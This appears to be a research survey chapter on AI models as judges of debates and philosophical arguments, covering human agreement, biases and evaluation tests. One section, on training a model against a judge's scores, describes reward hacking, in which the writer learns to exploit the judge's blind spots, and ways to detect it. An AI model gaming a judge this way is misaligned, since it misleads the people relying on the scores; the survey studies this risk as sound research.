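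Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *RankJudge* (2026) points out that an ambiguous pair of texts can mislead many judges at once, so ten verdicts on one pair contain less information than verdicts on ten different pairs. Margins of error will be too narrow if they are calculated as though the ten verdicts on one pair were independent.

Changing the judge is a simple way to look for bias. Moniri and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-3-70b as judge and repeated one model's debates against the other eight. Seven of the eight matches had the same winner as before. The exception was the match between Llama-2-13b, also made by Meta, and Mistral's Mixtral. Mixtral had won by five topics to none with GPT-4 as judge, but it lost by eight to four with Llama-3-70b.

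## Can AI judges stand in for human judges?

Comparing two AI judges, as Moniri and colleagues did, can't show which is right. Researchers need to compare both with human judges, preferably many for each text, because one person's score is noisy.

### 23 AI judges and 631 speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues used an unusually good set of human ratings from IBM's Project Debater research. It covers 631 speeches of about 600 words each, on 76 topics, and 15 people rated each speech from 1 to 5. Of these, 152 are transcripts of speeches by expert debaters, and six automatic systems produced the other 479. GPT-2 wrote some from scratch, other systems strung together existing sentences or arguments, and Project Debater produced the rest. To catch careless raters, the IBM researchers also included some deliberately poor speeches, which aren't among the 631.

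Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models almost the same instructions as the human raters, then measured agreement in two ways:

1. They took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated the weighted kappa between them. Then they replaced one person in each pair with a model, did the same for the other person, and averaged the results. If kappa doesn't fall, the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.
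2. They compared each model's scores with the average of the 15 human scores, using a version of Kendall's tau that can handle a five-point scale on one side and averages on the other. This measure is less noisy because it uses all 631 speeches.

By the first measure, several models did as well as people, and Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, did better. A model can agree with individuals more than they agree with each other if its scores contain less noise, so this doesn't show that Qwen judges better than a careful person. By both measures, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did clearly worse. But larger or generally more capable models didn't always do better. Two small Qwen models had higher kappas than GPT-4o did, and OpenAI's o3, one of the company's strongest models at the time, did poorly. All 23 models date from the first half of 2025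 or earlier, so current models may do better.

The mix of speeches probably makes the task easier than judging a real debate. A model that gave every expert's speech a 4 and every GPT-2 speech a 1 would get much of the order right, even if it couldn't tell a good expert speech from a mediocre one. Calculating tau on the 152 expert speeches alone would test this.

### The same order, but lower scores

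The stronger models mostly ranked the speeches in the same order as people did but gave them lower scores, especially the machine-written ones. Qwen-72B gave the experts' speeches about 4 on average, like the human raters, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, nearly two points less than people did. The gap between the two groups was therefore about 2.5 points in Qwen's scores, compared with less than a point in the human scores. This difference doesn't affect tau, which depends only on the order of the scores.

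Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong AI judges are more decisive and exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, and that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out the extremes. Averaging can explain why the human scores for individual speeches are less spread out, but it can't explain the two-point gap, because the average would also have been low if most people had given GPT-2's speeches a 1 or a 2.

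The human scores aren't necessarily right. For GPT-2's fuel-tax speech, with its impossible condition, a score near 1 seems fairer than one above 3. The human raters may have been generous, or read quickly and missed some of the nonsense. But a cut-off such as "publish speeches that score at least 3" would give very different results with Qwen's scores than with human ones. Adding a fixed number of points to Qwen's scores wouldn't solve this, because its scores for the experts were already close to the human ones.

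### Are GPT-4.1's speeches better than the experts'?

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two per topic, and gave them to five of the best AI judges, one from each model family. All five preferred them to the experts' speeches. Two of the judges, Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, are from different families than GPT-4.1, so a bias towards text from their own family doesn't explain their preference.

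Nobody collected human ratings for the new speeches. The AI judges had agreed with people about speeches by experts and much older systems, but that doesn't guarantee they would agree about GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1's speeches have paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' are transcripts of people talking. Sternlicht and colleagues sorted Llama-3.3-70B's explanations of its scores into common themes and found that it most often praised GPT-4.1's speeches for being coherent and clear. Those are merits in an opening speech, but a transcript can make a speaker look less coherent than they sounded, and the judges may have rewarded tidy writing more than people would.

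People might plausibly have preferred GPT-4.1's speeches too, since AI persuaders beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments used different models in conversation, and measured persuasion. Testing this with people, at 15 ratings for each of the 152 speeches, would take 2,280 ratings, about a quarter as many as the original set. Ideally, raters would hear GPT-4.1's and the experts' speeches in the same voice, or read the experts' speeches after an editor had tidied them.

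### Scores on philosophical arguments

LMCA, Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques, is a harder test because a judge has to work out whether an objection succeeds. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested more than 40 models against Emery Cooper's ratings, using the weighted ranking error, for which lower is better. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
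| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, but newer and larger models generally did better. Cooper and colleagues had thought that newer models might be worse judges if their makers had trained them harder to please users or had made them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

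In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index, on which random guessing scores 0. LMCA counts for 60%. A test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a multiple-choice test on decision theory count for 20% each. As of 10 August, the highest score was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. With LMCA's ceiling of about 85, the estimated ceiling for the whole index is

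0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Models are already close to the ceiling on the decision theory test, where Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the questions correctly.

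Opus 5's total of 73.6 shouldn't be read as a score for judging arguments, because the other two tests carry 40% of the weight. If it had scored 100 on both, it would have needed only 56 on LMCA, the argument-judging test, to reach the same total. Epoch AI publishes the LMCA scores separately. Those scores are correlations, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would not score any lower.

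### Does more reasoning help?

Many models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out extended reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of judges. One judge in each pair used this mode, and the other was the same model or a closely related one without it. Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change was 0.015, which is within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess was that thinking made so little difference because companies mostly train this mode on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

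A 2026 test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave a different result. Reasoning reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.8 by 23%, from 0.065 to 0.050, but reduced the error of Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, by only 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100.

The two results may not conflict, because the tests compared different things. In 2025, models could write out an assessment of each rubric item even with thinking switched off, so the test measured the effect of additional reasoning. In 2026, Opus 4.8 had to reply with only a number when it wasn't reasoning, so the test compared some reasoning with none. Opus 4.8 may also be better than older models at reasoning about philosophy. The 2026 test was small, so the size of the improvement it found is uncertain.

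Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia shows why a written assessment isn't always enough. The objection fails because the first premise only describes a belief. Opus 4 correctly wrote that the premise does this, but then wrote that it "smuggles in" a moral claim through the content of the belief, and accepted the objection. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Showing models worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

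### Training a judge on expert ratings

Reasoning also makes judging slower and more expensive, and the rating can change each time a model runs. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a way to train a cheaper judge, using Qwen 3.6-27B:

1. The prompt asks for a rating as a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. The model calculates a probability for each digit, and the researchers take the average. If it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is 7.4. No text is needed, and the same critique always gets the same rating.
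3. Training moves these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating.

The bell curve penalizes the model only slightly for a near miss, which makes sense because the expert is uncertain too. If only the average had to match, the model could rate a critique as middling by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest scores. The method also needs only ratings from the experts, which take much less time than writing example answers with full reasoning.

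The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways. Training on only a few hundred critiques reduced the error in every split and closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. Longer training looks promising, though it was tested on only one split. It reduced the error there from 0.076 to 0.053, compared with 0.111 before any training.

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. In one test set, the expert had scored 100 critiques at 0.1 or below, and the original model gave many of them very high ratings:

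| Who wrote the weak critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Share rated 0.9 or more by the original model | Share rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The difference may have arisen because the original model treated fluent, confident writing as good reasoning, or because Cooper and colleagues used AI judges to choose model-written critiques for the dataset. In either case, the two averages differ by only 0.10, while both are more than 0.5 above the expert's ratings, so leniency towards weak critiques in general was the bigger problem.

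Training could have improved the scores just by teaching the judge to recognise each author's style, which is a clue to quality in LMCA. To check, the researchers had the judge rate reworded versions of the critiques. The ratings barely changed, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the original model. The results were less consistent when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. The trained judge did worse than the original in two of the five divisions, though longer training seemed to help.

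These results make it unlikely that the judge had merely memorised phrases from the training set. They don't show that it follows the reasoning, since a reworded critique may keep the same structure, length and confident tone. The original model's ratings also barely changed with the wording, even though it had overrated many weak critiques, so a judge can pass a rewording test and still rate critiques badly.

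### Testing for order, length and self-preference

Researchers have found that AI judges can be influenced by the order in which they read texts, the length of the texts, and whether they wrote one of them. The simplest way to detect these biases is to vary one of these factors while keeping the quality of the argument the same.

**Order.** A judge that compares two speeches should pick the same one whichever comes first. Suppose an AI judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. In 75 pairs it picks the same speech both times, in 20 it picks whichever speech comes first, and in 5 it picks whichever comes second. Its verdict depends on the order, or on chance, in a quarter of the pairs. If chance alone were responsible, the 20 and the 5 should be about equal, so this judge favours the speech it reads first. Counting the 25 inconsistent pairs as draws removes the bias from the results but loses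 information about closely matched speeches. Judges that score one speech at a time, like those in the two studies above, can't favour the first of a pair.

**Length.** Longer arguments often get higher scores, but this doesn't prove bias because they may contain better reasons. A fairer test is to add sentences that only repeat what the argument has already said. Under the LMCA rubric, this should raise the score for dead weight but not the overall score. If an AI judge gives the padded version a higher overall score, it is rewarding length. Such a bias may partly explain why AI judges underrated the baseline program's short replies in the Touché competition. Length can't easily explain the preference for GPT-4.1's speeches, though, because Sternlicht and colleagues cut them off at 600 words, close to the average for the original speeches.

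**Self-preference.** An AI judge that gives its own speeches the highest scores may be biased, or it may just write the best speeches. Independent ratings can distinguish between these explanations. For example, models X and Y and a panel of people could each judge speeches by both models.

| Judge | Average for X's speeches | Average for Y's speeches | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
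| Model Y | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| People | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The human raters and both models rate X's speeches above Y's. But X's ratings put X's lead 0.4 higher than the human ratings do, and Y's put it 0.3 lower. Without the human ratings, we would know that the two models differed by 0.7 but not how much of this came from each. Sternlicht and colleagues found that AI judges tend to exaggerate the difference between strong and weak speeches. This could explain X's larger figure but not Y's smaller one, so it also helps to have both models as judges.

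### When can an AI judge replace a person?

Even a judge that passes all these tests won't match people perfectly, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. A correlation of 0.6 might be excellent for a task on which people barely agree and poor for one on which they nearly always do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the AI judge with each human rater in turn. The test works like this:

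1. At least three people rate the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are often enough.
2. The researchers set one person's ratings aside and check, for each text, whether that person or the AI came closer to the other people's ratings. A tie counts for both.
3. They test whether the AI did well enough against that person, allowing it to be slightly worse because it is cheaper.
4. They repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests. The AI passes if it "wins" against at least half of them.

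The allowance in the third step can change the result. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the human raters are online workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. Suppose Carla, Dev and Elif rate 200 speeches. The AI's ratings are at least as close as Dev's to Carla's and Elif's on 120 speeches (60%), and Dev's are at least as close as the AI's on 130 (65%). Both counts include 50 ties. Dev is therefore ahead by 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI wins (the p-value is about 0.008), but with an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't (the p-value is about 0.2). So the same ratings could justify replacing Dev if he is an expert but not if he is an online worker. An AI that passes is a reasonable substitute for the price, but it may still be a slightly worse judge.

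Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts. Results varied even within a single task, such as rating summaries, where most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. An AI judge that can replace people for one part of an argument rubric, such as clarity, may therefore not be able to replace them for another, such as strength.

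Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge by their measure gives every text the average of the human ratings, or the majority verdict if the ratings are categories. That is a sensible target when the differences between people are mostly noise, but not when they reflect a real split, like the one between farmers and commuters. A judge can also come close to the average while being poor at telling better texts from worse ones. On the same summaries, the ratings of a small model, Mistral-v3, had a correlation of 0.12 with people's, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. Yet 62% of the time, Mistral-v3 was at least as close to the other raters as the person set aside was, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues think this is partly because some scores were much more common than others, and they suggest a correction.

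The test needs the same people to rate many of the same texts, which rules out most collections of arguments. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) proposes a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the texts with three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the AI's rating, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The AI passes if researchers can be confident that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. This version would suit the debate speeches, which have 15 raters each but few pairs of raters who scored many of the same speeches.

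With the standard prompt, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. None of the 11 models tested on the "Persuasion" dataset passed. Human judges' agreement on it had an alpha of 0.31. To pass, an AI judge had to keep alpha above about 0.24, but even the best one lowered it to 0.18. The larger models did no better than the small ones. AI judges did better on Scruples, a collection of moral judgements about everyday situations, where replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. AI judges therefore don't fail on every subject that people disagree about, and researchers need to test them on the task they're studying.

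Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha, the measure of agreement among human raters, is at least 0.2, because below about 0.1 even random ratings can pass. Some argument datasets would probably fall below 0.2, including the single grades that Toledo and colleagues collected.

An AI judge can also pass overall but fail for part of the audience. Omar and colleagues used a dataset about whether chatbot conversations are safe, and four models passed when they pooled all the raters. When they separately tested 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Anyone who wants an AI judge to represent farmers as well as commuters should test it on each group, which requires at least three ratings of every speech from each.

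### Why agreement between AI judges isn't enough

Human ratings are expensive, and a majority vote among several AI judges is one alternative, but it improves on a single judge only if the judges don't all make the same mistakes. If five judges each pick the better speech 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, even though the judges always agree.

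AI judges seem to share mistakes, as Miyaguchi and Johnston found with the Touché debates. When Sternlicht and colleagues combined judges, three fairly weak models did slightly better together, but combining the strong ones had no effect. Similar blind spots among the strong judges would explain this, although the result doesn't prove they have them. Their agreement about GPT-4.1's speeches is therefore weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

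Agreement with people has a similar limit. Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect errors that an AI judge shares with the human raters. The test worked well on one set of images with known labels. Of 45 model-prompt combinations, 8 of the 9 that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Nobody can run this check on ratings of contested arguments. If a confident statistic that doesn't support the conclusion impresses both people and the AI judge, the AI will pass the test, and its scores will be wrong in the same way as theirs.

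### When a model trains on the judge's scores

An AI judge can also supply the reward for training another model, which learns to write whatever gets high scores. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents this as a natural next step for its fine-tuned judge, though the researchers haven't tested it yet. The paper expects a major challenge to be "reward hacking", where the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of learning to argue better.

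Picking the critiques that a judge scores highest favours those it overrates, even before any training. Suppose each score is the critique's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The typical critique that scores 0.4 above average is then only 0.2 above average in true quality, and the other 0.2 is error. This happens even though the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. Training the writer on these scores makes the problem worse because the writer can learn which features the judge overrates and use them more often. The correlation measured on old critiques then no longer applies to the new ones.

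A writer trained on the original Qwen model's scores could often earn nearly full marks without finding a single good objection. The fine-tuned judge gave no such rating to any of the test critiques that lacked a good objection, but nobody had written those critiques to fool it. A writer trained against it might find weaknesses that the test set doesn't reveal. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness made the replies slightly less accurate.

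A second AI judge that plays no part in the training can help detect some of this. If the writer's scores keep rising with the first judge but level off with the second, the writer is probably exploiting the first. This won't reveal exploitation of weaknesses the two judges share, so experts still need to rate some of the new critiques without seeing the AI scores. Cooper and colleagues already add to their dataset critiques that AI judges wrongly rated highly. Repeating this during training, and retraining the judge each time, would make its known weaknesses harder to exploit, but experts would have to keep rating new critiques until training ended.

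## What can be checked without asking who argued better?

Some faults in an argument don't depend on which side is right. For example, a critic can point out the revenue problem in GPT-4.1's fuel-tax speech without deciding whether the tax should rise. Researchers have built checks for several such faults. These checks cover less than an overall score does, and a bad argument can pass any one of them.

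### Do a model's beliefs fit together?

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that utilitarianism is the right theory of ethics. In a separate conversation, it gives a 55% chance that utilitarianism is right *and* requires rich people to give away most of their income. The second claim can't be more probable than the first, because it is true only if the first is. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, and we don't need to know the right theory of ethics to see this.

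Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) to look for such conflicts. Each item is a constraint that a model's answers should satisfy, such as giving A at least as high a probability as A and B both being true. The questions go to separate instances of the model, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. Some items ask for orders of preference instead of probabilities. For example, someone who prefers a fuel tax to a ban on petrol cars, and a ban to doing nothing, should prefer the tax to doing nothing.

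The dataset contains close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which language models wrote and an automatic pipeline checked. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 of them (about 4%), and only those count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The human check matters because a badly written constraint can make sensible answers look inconsistent, for instance if A means something slightly different in the second question.

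Even the best models are still well below perfect consistency on ACCoRD. By contrast, *LogiConBench*, a benchmark of harder logic problems, reports that leading models exceed 95% accuracy on earlier tests of logical consistency. The scales differ, but models may be better at following logical rules in an exercise than at keeping their views on philosophy consistent.

Cooper and colleagues say that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, we shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default. That seems right, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good. A model that gives a 90% chance that the Earth is flat, and an 80% chance that it is flat and governments are hiding this, is consistent. So is a model that answers 50% to both questions because it has no relevant information. Varying the constraints makes it harder to pass by giving the same answer every time,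 but a coherent false view can pass any set of them.

### Do the sources support the claims?

An evidence check compares claims with documents rather than with each other. *ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) describes a benchmark built from ProCon.org, a website that publishes arguments for and against contested policies. The benchmark includes about 6,500 documents cited by the site, on 98 topics. A program searches these documents and writes an argument for one side. An AI judge then scores how relevant the documents are to the topic and how "grounded" the argument is, meaning how far the documents support it.

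To test the relevance scores, Dhole and colleagues replaced some of the retrieved documents with random ones from other topics. They counted a document as relevant if ProCon had cited it on the topic. One version of the judge gave the whole set of documents one score, and another judged each document separately.

| Documents replaced | True share relevant | Single score | Share relevant when judged separately |
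|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The single score is almost useless here, since it rose when the share of random documents went from 20% to 50%. Judging documents separately gave figures that were slightly too high but followed the true share closely. (The true share falls faster than the replacements alone would explain, so the percentages in the first column may not mean quite what they seem to.)

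To test groundedness, Dhole and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite sentences in ProCon's arguments so that they contradicted the sources. For example, a sentence about at least six deaths from a "laundry pod challenge" became a claim that TikTok's challenges hadn't caused any deaths. The AI judges' scores fell as the number of false sentences rose from none to 5 to 20, in arguments that averaged 32 sentences. But the judges couldn't reliably detect smaller differences, such as 2 versus 5. Small numbers of false sentences are probably the more important case, because a whole argument can depend on one false statistic. Dhole and colleagues conclude that AI judges can estimate relevance but can't reliably assess groundedness. They used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

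Checking the evidence helped GPT-4o judge overall quality. When it had to assess relevance and groundedness before comparing arguments, its agreement with human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.18 to between 0.40 and 0.43.

A fully grounded argument can still be bad. The source may be wrong, and some of the documents behind arguments on contested topics are misleading. The claims may also be true but irrelevant. The preschool studies Project Debater cited could all have passed this check without answering Natarajan's objection about the budget.

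### How strong is a claim after the replies?

Researchers can represent an objection like Natarajan's in an argument graph, which shows each claim and draws arrows for support and attack. Here is part of Asha and Ben's debate about the fuel tax:

```
E --supports--> T <--attacks-- R <--attacks-- F <--attacks-- G
```

T is the claim that the tax should rise, E that more expensive fuel would cut emissions, R that rural drivers would lose out, F that a fixed rebate would protect those drivers, and G that governments often drop rebates.

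A "semantics" for such a graph is a rule for working out how acceptable each claim is once the others have had their effect. One widely used rule is QuAD (quantitative argumentation debate). Every claim starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and the rule then works along the arrows:

- With attackers only: strength = weight × (1 − attacker's strength), with another such factor for each further attacker.
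- With supporters only: strength = 1 − (1 − weight) × (1 − supporter's strength), again with another factor for each further supporter.
- With both: strength = the average of the two results.

If every claim starts at 0.5, the strengths are:

| Claim | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| G: governments drop rebates | Starting weight | 0.50 |
| F: a rebate protects rural drivers | 0.5 × (1 − 0.50) | 0.25 |
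| R: rural drivers lose out | 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) | 0.375 |
| E: dearer fuel cuts emissions | Starting weight | 0.50 |
| T: the tax should rise | Average of 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) and 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.50) | 0.53 |

Without G, T would have a strength of 0.56, so Ben's doubt about rebates weakens Asha's side by about 0.03. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and people who dispute the result can say which weight or arrow they would change.

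But those changes can reverse the result. A farmer who gives R a starting weight of 0.9 gets 0.46 for T, while a commuter who gives it 0.1 gets 0.61. Giving every claim the same weight treats a guess and a well-documented fact alike, even if it may seem neutral.

The result depends just as much on which arrows are drawn. If Asha's point about air pollution goes in as a second supporter of T, with a weight of 0.5, T rises to 0.59. But someone who counts air pollution and emissions as one issue would draw a single supporter and leave T at 0.53. Under this rule, even a supporter with a strength of 0 can change the result. With R as its only neighbour, T has a strength of 0.31, but adding such a supporter raises it to 0.41 because the rule then averages two results. Rago and colleagues published a revised rule in 2016 to avoid such jumps.

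### Do models rank claims as the rule does?

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave the claims from each debate to four models from 2024, as a numbered list without the arrows, and asked them to rank the claims from strong to weak. They compared each model's ranking with the one QuAD gives when every claim starts at 0.5. They used 19 short debates from the website Debatepedia and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury. The table gives the average Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relation between the rankings.

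| Instructions | Debatepedia | *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the claims | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Reason step by step, after three worked examples | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Models did better on shorter debates. With the best instructions, tau was 0.35 for the act with 11 claims, 0.25 for the one with 39, and 0.19 for the one with 33. When the researchers rearranged the Debatepedia claims without changing the graph, tau for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.40 to 0.30, so the model had partly relied on where claims appeared.

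It's less clear that a low tau means poor judgement. In a debate about random breath tests for drivers, one claim cites a finding that alcohol-related crashes fell by 20% in states with sobriety checkpoints, compared with states without them. Its strength is halved to 0.25 because it is attacked by another claim, that heavy drinkers don't respond to deterrence. The claim that random tests don't necessarily reduce drunk driving cites no evidence, but it gets 0.75 because another claim supports it and none attacks it. A model that ranked the crash finding higher would lose marks, even though its instructions were to consider logical strength as well as attacks and supports. Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier research found that its principles match human judgements. But with equal starting weights, the test measures whether models can follow a debate's structure, not whether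 they notice which claims have good evidence.

### Who draws the graph?

People drew the graphs for that test, and their agreement on the arrows had a kappa of 0.70 for Debatepedia and 0.74 for the play. That is good by the standards of argument research, but some arrows remain debatable. When the models drew the arrows themselves after seeing three worked examples, their F1 was 0.71 on Debatepedia and 0.56 on the play.

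Artificial sentences are easier to work with. In *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) generated statements from known graphs that show which claims fit together. When a graph had few links, OpenAI's small reasoning models recovered it perfectly about half the time.

Ordinary writing also leaves premises unstated. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to pick out a text's claims, find its main conclusion and work backwards through the reasons. An optional step adds unstated premises. In one example, the argument is that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the premise that the teacher must do what the college board says. The argument seems to need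 something like this, but the argument's author didn't write it, and a critic who attacks it may be attacking the system's wording.

Some objections target the inference from one claim to another. If someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained, a person who replies that the sprinkler was on accepts that the lawn is wet but disputes that this shows it rained. Pirozelli and colleagues add a point to the graph for such an objection to attack. If a graph has arrows only between claims, whoever draws it has to aim the objection at a claim instead, which can change the scores.

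### Can a model reconstruct an argument?

A judge who can't find an argument's premises and conclusion is unlikely to score it well. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this skill in July 2026, using arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Models had to supply the conclusion when given the premises, and the premises when given the conclusion.

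One example is the experience machine argument. The machine is an imaginary device that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would be irrational. It isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement have intrinsic value. So pleasure isn't the only thing with intrinsic value.

Twelve leading models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 by F1, which looks poor. But the instructions asked for every conclusion that the premises support, while the answer key had only one. Suppose a model lists four conclusions, including the right one. It finds everything in the key, but only a quarter of its answers match, so

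F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

A model that gave only the right conclusion would score 1. Models also lost points for splitting a claim. If the answer key had "deception and breaking promises are wrong" as one claim and a model listed it as two, the model could score 0.

Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for five models. Telling them how many premises to give raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models improved by similar amounts. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Those scores overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the best instructions after seeing the results. In a fairer comparison, they gave every model the same improved instructions, and the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. So format accounts for a good deal of the low scores, though how much depends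 on the comparison.

The corrected scores are still hard to interpret. Removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, probably because these famous arguments were already in the training data. A single model wrote all the reference arguments, and the AI judge's agreement with a human grader had a kappa of only 0.52. There is also no human score for comparison. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can reconstruct an argument accurately, since a faithful reconstruction of a bad argument gets full marks.

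### Can the arguer answer the standard objections?

Once a judge knows what kind of argument it is, there may be a ready-made list of objections to try. Walton, Reed and Macagno catalogued about sixty common patterns of reasoning, which they call argumentation schemes, and attached critical questions to each. Practical reasoning is one such scheme. Someone has a goal, an action would achieve it, and so they should take the action. If the goal is to cut emissions and the action is to raise the fuel tax, the questions include:

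| Critical question | For the fuel tax |
|---|---|
| Would the action achieve the goal? | Do people drive much less when fuel costs more? |
| Is there a better way to achieve it? | Would charging drivers by the mile work better? |
| Does the action conflict with other goals? | Would lower fuel use shrink the revenue for roads and rebates? |

The last question exposes the revenue problem in GPT-4.1's speech. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI reasoning, points out that evaluators can choose the right list of questions instead of having to invent objections. They then record which questions the arguer answered, which it avoided and which defeated the argument.

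Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned this into a test in September 2026. They used 200 moral dilemmas without a clearly preferred answer, and nine models:

1. The model reaches a verdict and justifies it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme, usually from a list of 13, and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
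3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score each answer on Govier's three conditions for cogency, then score the defence as a whole.

Where possible, the researchers ran the last three steps twice, once on the justification and once on the reasoning the model wrote before its verdict. No step requires a view on what the model should have decided, so two models could reach opposite verdicts and both do well.

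The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on anything, and a person settled the rest. Only 18.2% of the scored defences failed, and two judges who each failed about that share at random would agree 70% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.65, which is still fairly good. Agreement was only about 70% for defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, the two models whose defences failed most often.

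| Model | Average score, 0 to 1 | Defences that failed on something |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% |

Claude and DeepSeek have the same average but very different failure rates. Nearly all of Claude's failures involved sufficiency, mostly because its defence as a whole didn't deal adequately with the questions. GPT-5.4 failed Claude on sufficiency about as often as Claude failed itself, so the result isn't due to one unusual judge. Llama's figure is less reliable because Llama often didn't follow the required answer format, and the judges then scored the wrong text.

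The models' defences of their earlier reasoning scored slightly better than their defences of the justifications they gave to readers. The gap was at most 0.04 on any criterion, and may exist because models defending their reasoning could see both texts. The scheme changed between the reasoning and the justification in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be noise, since a single AI judge classified every text. But if they are real, a reader who sees only the justification may misunderstand why the model decided as it did.

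Henselmans and colleagues found that weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained words such as "might" and "could" roughly 50% more often. Models contradicted or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1% of the defences. Far more often, they weakened a claim after someone questioned it. The researchers admit that their scoring can't distinguish justified caution from evasion.

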